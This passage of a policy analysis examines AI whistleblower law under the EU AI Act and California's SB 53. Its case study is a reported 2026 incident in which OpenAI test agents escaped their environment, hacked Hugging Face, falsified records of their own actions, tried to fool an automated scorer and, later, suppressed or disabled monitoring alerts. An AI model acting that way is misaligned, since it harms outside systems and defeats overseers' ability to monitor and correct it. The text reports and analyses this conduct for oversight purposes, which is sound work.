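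The Code also gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk within a company, including staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people use and managers act on, and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy. It also includes not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Because these are only examples, a company that lacks one has not necessarily broken the Code, and an employee could not sue on that basis. The example about retaliation is still useful because it is not limited to people who work in Europe.

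It is harder to say what an insider can report before a model goes on sale. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still excludes pre-release research, testing and development. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model.

An employee may have a better case once the company has set a release date. In the example of the missing ninth test, the Californian product engineer had no violation to report a month before the release, but a colleague in Dublin could already argue that an unlawful release was "very likely to occur" and report it under the Directive.

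### What the AI Office can do with a tip

The Office's main powers over general-purpose models began on the same day as the whistleblower protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a model's provider since 2 August 2026. If a tip concerns a missing test, the Office can ask the provider for its list of planned tests and the logs of the tests it ran. A provider that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

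The Office can also test the model itself. SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) requires it to consult the AI Board, a group of national representatives, before testing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access it demands can include the source code, the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal which tests they run.

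In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53. In theory, a well-documented tip sent two weeks before a release could lead the Commission to block it, although the AI Office's timetable allows three months just to update the whistleblower.

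The Digital Omnibus gave the Office further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The Office can order the company to preserve documents, and during an inspection its officials can copy records and question staff. They can enter only premises in the EU.

The value of these powers depends on whether the Office has staff who can understand a test log. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise but leaves the number to the EU's budget procedure.

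### An engineer in San Francisco reports to Brussels

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for an American developer, under a California contract. The company sells a general-purpose model in Europe and has told the AI Office that only 40 employees can copy the model's weights. In November 2026 she discovers that an old debugging tool lets about 900 people copy them. Her manager wants to leave the problem until after the next release. She sends the AI Office an anonymous report and attaches the list of people who have access.

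The AI Office can act on her report. The AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. Koivula and Koch use inadequate cybersecurity as their example of a breach that an employee might report. The AI Office could ask her through the inbox what the tool is called, then demand the access records from the company without mentioning a tip. It could not search the company's San Francisco office, but it could fine the company for withholding the records or for weak security.

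She probably has no protection against dismissal under EU law. AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* both conclude that workers in the United States can use the channel but that the EU cannot protect them from retaliation. Even in Europe, getting a job back is a matter for national courts, not the AI Office.

According to Koivula and Koch, protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, regardless of citizenship. An engineer working in San Francisco under an Irish contract and a colleague working in Berlin under an American one would both be covered. The Directive does not specify where the work must take place. A lawyer could therefore argue that it protects anyone who reports a breach of EU law, but an American court would have little reason to apply rules addressed to European governments.

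If the company identifies and fires her, she will have to rely on American law, which was not written for reports to foreign regulators. SB 53 does not list them as recipients. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify. It is also unclear whether the AI Office counts as a government agency. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to American officials and to lawyers. The company could sue her over the list she attached, and the EU rule that makes such a disclosure lawful might not protect her in a California court.

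She would be safer if she also reported the problem in California. If giving 900 people access breaks the security rules in the company's safety framework, it may also violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect a report to the Attorney General. AIWI adds that she might qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if the company materially misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to the SEC separately.

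Making two reports could still lead to a difficult case, because the company might say that it fired her for sending confidential files to Brussels, not for contacting the Attorney General. If she showed that the California report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the Brussels report alone. A judge would then have to decide whether an employer can defend a dismissal by citing a report to a foreign regulator.

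Her anonymity therefore matters more than it would for an employee in Dublin, and it is not secure. The company's records may show who opened the access list that week. The AI Office's procedure could also expose her. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a company facing a fine can see every document that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they are not allowed to share it with the company.

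The regulation treats people who supply documents voluntarily as having agreed to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the company's defence. The article on access does not mention whistleblowers, and how it fits with the Office's promise to ask for their consent before sharing anything that identifies them is unclear. The Office could largely avoid the problem by obtaining the access list from the company and citing that copy in its findings.

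## The Hugging Face break-in: what insiders, investigators and the public learned, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Two of its employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests, but the public learned of the warnings only at the end of September.

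The first row of the table below is based on emails seen by The New York Times, whose article Business Standard ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The other dates up to 21 July come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The last row gives an allegation from California's lawsuit, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

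| 2026 | What happened | What worked, failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring. Executives answer that the tests must move quickly. | The warning reached people who could act on it, but the employees say no new safeguards followed. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Staff noticed, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know. |
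| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue. | The alarm worked. The decision to continue was a mistake. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a system that the agents had brought down, then resumes testing. | The repair held for about a day. |
| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI had not switched on its monitors of the models' reasoning for these tests. |
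| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. | The victim's own detection and disclosure worked. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, finds the connection and announces it. | Detection was late, but voluntary disclosure was quick. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports. | Outside investigation worked within limits that OpenAI set. No law required one. |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports the employees' warnings. | The press revealed an exchange that nobody had reported before. |
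| 16 November | California sues, alleging that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents. | State investigators obtained a figure that the public did not have. |

### The warnings inside OpenAI

The executives told the two employees that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The exchange is well documented because the Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards rests on the employees' word. According to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

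OpenAI's own account supports the substance of the warning. The company had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it has improved its monitoring since the attack, knowing what to look for, so the monitors it had in the spring might have done worse.

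A hotline would probably not have helped the two employees much, since they had already reached the top of the company. SB 53 may have given them a way to reach the directors without relying on the executives. If they were covered employees, the company would have had to tell the directors about a report made through its anonymous process within about three months, but an email to an executive carries no such guarantee. The public does not know whether they used that process.

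By 27 June, OpenAI's on-call team had established that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised message board. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know the board existed eight days later. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post published the same day also says that they should have.

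### Hugging Face spoke first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in an announcement quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI (2026) made its first statement on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the week before.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

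According to the later technical report, OpenAI's security team discovered an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before that discovery. OpenAI's first statement is easy to misread as saying that the team discovered the attack on Hugging Face, because it described that attack immediately before saying that the team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

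OpenAI would probably have discovered its agents' role even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, since it found the credentials itself. It is less certain that OpenAI would have told the public, since California officials did not think SB 53 required it to report the attack. Hugging Face also released its full account first. According to Fortune, Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, when OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later.

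### How METR investigated

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, to analyse how the agents had behaved (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits.

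The investigators started with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. They also received the contents of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

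METR's report corrected the public account in two ways. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had believed that one or two agents carried it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also found that the agents already knew how to produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer. OpenAI had told the public in July that its models broke in to steal the answers.

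OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in late May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Nearly all the evidence METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its response to the attack or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

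OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its investigators relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts because they were so long. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

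The two employees' warning was about monitoring, which is a safeguard, so these terms put it outside the investigation. Even if one of the nine researchers had told METR about the emails, METR had agreed not to assess the problem they described, and OpenAI could have redacted any mention of them. That researcher would also have had little legal protection, since SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers who had been in private contact with Greenblatt, and the two sides dispute the reasons.

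On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress sent OpenAI questions, including whether it ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). This was close to what the two employees had complained about. In a later letter, 20 House Democrats pointed out that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings (Constantin, 2026). Casar (2026) also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, but a letter from members of Congress cannot compel a company to hand anything over.

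### Later incidents and California's lawsuit

More incidents came out over the autumn. The Times article, as 杨 summarises it, describes more than ten in which OpenAI's systems misbehaved without being told to, including attempts to break into US government websites. Independent security researchers told the newspaper they had also found flaws in OpenAI's systems that let them read employees' internal communications, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. Such a flaw could also expose a whistleblower's confidential report.

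A complaint filed on 16 November by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI did not tell the public about roughly two-thirds of them. It is hard to judge from the count how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and some may have been minor.

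Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments and misleading the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The employees' emails could help him prove that, because they would show that executives knew about the monitoring problem beforehand. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. That is far less than the maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53, so the court orders are likely to matter more than the penalties unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

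OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Sabin 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation (The Decoder). But similar incidents at other companies do not answer Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public about the problem.

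### Whether an outside route would have changed the outcome

If the two employees were covered by SB 53 and wrote their emails in 2026, the law formally gave them a protected way to warn someone outside OpenAI. In that case, the break-in can't be blamed simply on the lack of one. They could have reported that the lack of monitoring violated OpenAI's published framework, if they had grounds to think so. A warning of catastrophic risk would have been harder to justify, since even the attack that followed fell far short of the law's threshold.

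They would also have needed a recipient who could act within weeks. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI ten weeks after the company publicly accepted responsibility for the attack, and his office would probably not have acted any faster on a confidential complaint about monitoring. SB 53 gives no state agency a clear power to suspend a test. The EU's AI Office could have received a report from California, but it could not demand documents from OpenAI until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

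On the other hand, the remedy was simple, since OpenAI already had monitors and only had to extend them to its hacking tests. A letter from the attorney general asking why it had not done so might have changed the executives' minds. The attorney general would have had an even stronger case for intervening if he or she had also heard from the team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May.

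Monitoring might not have been enough to prevent the break-in, since OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. A way for employees to report concerns outside the company could plausibly have prevented it, but only if the report reached an official who understood the evidence and could get OpenAI to respond by early July. Protection from retaliation would have made the employees safer, but it would not have given them such an official to report to.

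### Whether mandatory incident reporting would have been enough

Even if incident reporting had been mandatory, the employees would still have needed a way to raise concerns outside the company, because they were warning about a missing safeguard before there was any incident to report.

A broader rule than California's could have covered the signs that came later, for example by requiring developers to report every time a model reached the internet against their restrictions. OpenAI's staff saw this happen in late May, so under California's 15-day limit a report would have been due around mid-June, a month before the attack. If staff had recognised a reportable incident only when the alert came on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply from January, it would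 have been due on 30 June.

Any such rule depends on someone at the company deciding that an event must be reported. The on-call staff did not think the activity on 27 June was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have thought it worth reporting. A colleague who disagreed would have needed a protected way to tell the state that a report was missing.

A reporting duty would have changed little about how the attack was disclosed, because the deadline would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection, and the company told the public the next day. It would have made more difference to the incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose. Two departing AI researchers, Joe Benton and Josh Engels, have said publicly that no federal law requires companies to disclose incidents of this kind. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not add such a requirement.

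METR's findings could help OpenAI argue that the attack did not fall under SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents falsified some records of their own actions but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. An employee could reply that a false record misleads whoever reads it, and the statute does not clearly settle who is right.

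### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all tests and reinforcement-learning runs where they use tools. Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff could not have let the 27 June test continue just because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

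These changes address the gap the two employees described and the failure to pass on what staff saw in May, but not the problem of executives who hear a warning and put the release date first. A direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee would have let the employees take their concerns there after the executives had answered them.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether the new safeguards work. On 29 October, OpenAI announced that in a replay of the attack its new monitors had raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, Constantin reports. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and METR's agreement excluded the company's planned fixes. California's complaint raises a further problem, according to Boone. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

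## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had invited. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They say they were doing their jobs and that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

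OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But the dispute has exposed a gap in American whistleblower statutes, which give little or no protection to an employee who tells a private evaluator about a danger, even when the employer has asked that evaluator to investigate.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, dates the dismissals to 1 October. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) gives the same date, placing them two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on 29 September. OpenAI may have acted a day or two earlier, but this is only an inference from the timing of the coverage. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1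 October, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried the company's statement by 11:04 a.m. San Francisco time, which leaves little room for a dismissal that morning. OpenAI wrote on Friday 9 October that it had parted ways with the three "last week", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

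The three researchers gave their side on 8 October in posts on X and in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The table draws on the letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and on two news reports that quote the posts, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

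| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied why newer models' reasoning had become harder to monitor; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Tested models for misaligned behaviour; worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and top executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
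| Wang | Managed safety programmes and co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI disputes this account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly identified the information involved, the rule it says they broke or the occasion.

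The Journal gives the most detailed account of the company's inquiry, cited here from Free Press Journal's summary. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had worked on METR's investigation. They had reportedly set the messages to disappear. OpenAI suspected them of passing on details of its model designs.

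The inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source and say the article damaged their work on limits that all companies would accept. They also mention a rumour that one of them shared a board-level memo. They write that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they have had no chance to answer it.

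Disappearing messages leave little record, so it may be impossible for OpenAI to show what the researchers disclosed, or for the researchers to show that they disclosed nothing. Many people who are careful about security use the setting for ordinary conversation, so its use is weak evidence of a leak. Using it would be harder to defend if OpenAI had told staff to keep a record of their contacts with investigators. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had done so, and the researchers write that the company was still working out its internal policies during the investigation.

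### OpenAI's case

OpenAI has good reason to control what its safety staff tell outsiders, because they work on unreleased models and know things that a rival or a foreign government would pay for. Free Press Journal reported that, shortly before the dismissals, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company dealing with suspected espionage and an apparent leak of a model's design would be careless not to look for the source. Korbak had studied the feature of Astra that the article described, so he was an obvious person to ask.

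Secrecy also serves safety, because someone who steals a model or learns how to build one can run it without the developer's safeguards. This is why SB 53 requires a safety framework to cover the security of model weights. If safety staff could ignore confidentiality rules whenever they thought the cause was good, a spy or a careless colleague could claim the same excuse.

Private conversations can damage an evaluation too. METR had agreed to answer seven set questions and to let OpenAI redact non-public information. An employee who discussed the investigation privately with an investigator could get around both terms, even with good intentions. They could also hurt METR, because critics could ask whether its conclusions came from the transcripts or from a friend inside the company.

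OpenAI could have respectable reasons for withholding the details. Describing the information could reveal it, and publicly accusing a named person of a specific leak risks a defamation suit. Some of the company's other conduct also supports its denial. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, and a research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development. Only three people are known to have lost their jobs in this affair, although Wang was more prominent than most signatories because she had coined the petition's term "pacing".

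These arguments justify strict rules, but OpenAI still has to show that the three broke them. If the rules were changing during the summer, a fair employer would normally have warned them first. Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation because, by her account, she reported her own mistake at once and the IT department was at fault. OpenAI may know of other violations, but it has not described any.

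### Why evaluators need staff who can talk

METR's investigation depended on people like Korbak. OpenAI first supplied an incomplete set of transcripts, and the investigators had to notice this themselves. An employee who knows the company's systems can tell an investigator which log is missing or why a file has an odd name, but staff who fear for their jobs will answer only the questions they are asked.

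Safety information is also hard to separate from trade secrets. Astra reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. An evaluator needs to know about that design because OpenAI's monitors look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, while a competitor would want to know about it for the performance gain. An engineer who explains the design to METR is therefore disclosing a trade secret as well as giving a safety warning. The concern was plausible, since OpenAI's own paper on Astra, as Koch points out, describes the model as harder to monitor.

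Inspecting personal phones could silence people who have leaked nothing. A phone may contain messages to a lawyer or the Attorney General's office, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, so someone who has quietly contacted the state would have good reason to fear a leak inquiry. The researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though they have an interest in saying so and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff since the dismissals. The fear would be reasonable, because Korbak had an official role in the investigation and still cannot say what he did wrong.

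### Whether the contact was whistleblowing

To win a whistleblower case, the three would have to show that they made a protected disclosure. Their own account of the outside contacts makes this difficult. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and all three deny giving confidential information to outsiders. If so, the contacts were ordinary assigned work and may not have included any report of danger or wrongdoing. No public account describes any of them telling METR or Greenblatt that OpenAI had broken the law or endangered the public, although members of Congress have called them "apparent whistleblowers".

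If Korbak had told METR that OpenAI broke its published safety framework by leaving dangerous tests unmonitored, neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 would have protected him. SB 53 probably covered him as an employee, since his work concerned whether people can catch a model that evades monitoring, but it does not list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Section 1102.5, as LawAI explains, protects reports to the government or inside the company, and METR's staff were neither officials nor his colleagues.

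The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has not passed, would give him a slightly better argument. It covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate misconduct. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and gave it access. But METR took no payment and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack, so a judge might not accept that it had authority to investigate misconduct. A private chat with Greenblatt would be even harder to fit under the bill's wording.

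The table shows who could receive such a report with legal protection, assuming that its content qualifies under each law.

| Recipient | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
| METR, during its investigation | No | No | Arguable |
| Greenblatt, in a private chat | No | No | Unlikely |

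The amendments to the federal bill proposed in July 2026 would protect METR if OpenAI cut off its access because of a critical report, but they would not by themselves help an employee who had spoken to METR. A simpler change would be for each law's list of recipients to include any evaluator that has a written agreement with the developer. The extra risk to trade secrets would be modest, and much smaller than the risk of protecting disclosures to the press, since such evaluators already see non-public material and can be bound to keep it confidential.

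The researchers would have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed model monitoring with board members and senior executives, and the Journal says all three campaigned internally to keep the workings of AI systems visible. If one of them told a manager that an unmonitored model could escape control and cause a catastrophe, or that releasing it would violate the company's framework, that report may have been protected. It would have stayed protected even if the same person later told Greenblatt too much.

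Section 1102.5 covers an employee's report of a violation even if making such reports is part of the job, so Korbak's assignment to find problems would not remove his protection. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation could also help with any report made since about the start of July, a period that includes the whole Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI would then cite the Signal chats and its information policies. If the researchers still showed that their reports had contributed to the dismissals, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

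The content of those internal reports could still defeat the claim. Arguing that the whole industry should keep models' reasoning readable is closer to recommending a policy than to reporting a violation or a specific danger. LawAI also says that California's whistleblower laws cover only people whose employment contracts are governed by Californian law, so each of the three would need to check their contract.

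### The safety executive dismissed in January

Retaliation is hard to prove, even after a clear warning, if the employer gives another reason for the dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, an American radio station that summarised a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

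A court would have to decide whether her opposition counted as a protected report. An executive who objects to a product is not necessarily reporting a violation, and erotica falls far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 might apply if she had warned, for example, that the company would illegally expose children to the material. The public account does not show whether she did.

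If she had made a protected report, the contributing-factor test would require her to show that her opposition played a part in the decision, but not to disprove the discrimination complaint. Useful evidence might include a complaint that surfaced only after she objected, an executive's irritated messages, or a male manager who kept his job after a similar accusation. Most of this would be in OpenAI's files, and she might not see it until well into a lawsuit. If the complaint was genuine and serious, OpenAI could win even if some executives were glad to see her go.

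Outsiders can't settle the matter from two opposing statements. Assuming that every dismissed critic was retaliated against would be unfair to the colleague who may have had a real grievance, but accepting every employer's explanation would make critics easy to remove, since most people who work for years do something that a company could later cite.

The three researchers might have a stronger position in court than she does. A discrimination complaint comes from an identifiable person and leaves a file that the company can produce. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the researchers is so general that the company would have to supply the details under oath, and a court could treat late or inconsistent details as a sign of pretext. In public, though, the vagueness helps OpenAI because the researchers have nothing specific to rebut.

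### The White House accord and the letter from Congress

OpenAI dismissed the researchers just as it was promising outside evaluators more access. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and that the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access. On 29 September its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's four commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding", include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

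Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. Korbak's account supports this argument, but OpenAI says the violations went beyond what Korbak describes. A promise to work with an evaluator also doesn't specify what each employee may tell it.

Regulators and employees cannot enforce a promise that is only morally binding. OpenAI could change that by writing the commitment into its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If OpenAI then denied its evaluator access, an employee could report a violation of California law to the Attorney General.

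Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. An organisation that needs a developer's permission to do its work is badly placed to criticise how that developer treats its staff.

Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered the sharing grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested that Altman promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety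 information. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals may still come out in court. California's lawsuit of 16 November is about the break-in and OpenAI's safety practices, not the dismissals. But Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the break-in, so they are obvious witnesses, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse them from testifying. OpenAI's lawyers might then try to discredit them by describing what the company says they did wrong.

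### Contract terms that would make permitted contact clear

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. More than two years later, Korbak and colleagues were still asking the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

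The agreement between a developer and an evaluator could settle most of this before the work starts. Six terms would help:

1. **Scope.** The agreement lists what staff may discuss freely, what they may never share (such as model weights), and who decides about anything else. That person must answer within two working days.
2. **Records.** Staff and evaluators communicate through one approved channel that keeps every message. The evaluator holds the record. If the developer has a specific suspicion, a neutral lawyer can search it, so the company has less reason to ask for personal phones.
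3. **Discipline.** The developer may not punish anyone for what they say within the agreed scope and channel. If it alleges a breach, it must state the rule, the information and the date in writing, and someone outside the employee's management line must hear the reply before any dismissal.
4. **Changes.** A new restriction applies only after staff have received it in writing.
5. **Authorities.** Nothing in the agreement stops staff or evaluators from reporting a danger or violation to a public authority.
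6. **Notice.** If the developer removes an employee who has been the evaluator's contact, during the work or in the six months after it, it must tell the evaluator, which may publish that fact.

A contract between OpenAI and METR would normally bind only those two organisations. The employees would need the same promises in their own contracts, or a clause that lets them enforce the agreement. Developers might reasonably object that a permanent record of candid conversations is a security risk, but the alternative is to have the same conversations on personal phones.

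Under these terms, a dispute like Korbak's would depend on messages that a neutral person could read. Private Signal chats about the investigation would not be protected, so OpenAI would have a stronger case against anyone who used them. Balesni's talks with other companies were not part of an evaluation and would need their own written mandate. Most of the terms would have done little for Wang, whose dispute concerns an executive's inbox. The rule on discipline could have given her a hearing, but only if OpenAI applied it to every dismissal of safety staff.

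## What finance and aviation show about protected reporting

The AI whistleblower laws are too new to show whether they work, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Since 2011, the SEC, the American securities regulator, has paid people who report securities fraud. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA keeps their names from the aviation regulator. Aviation also has a cautionary case in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flaws some insiders had noticed before its first fatal crash.

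### How the SEC pays for a tip

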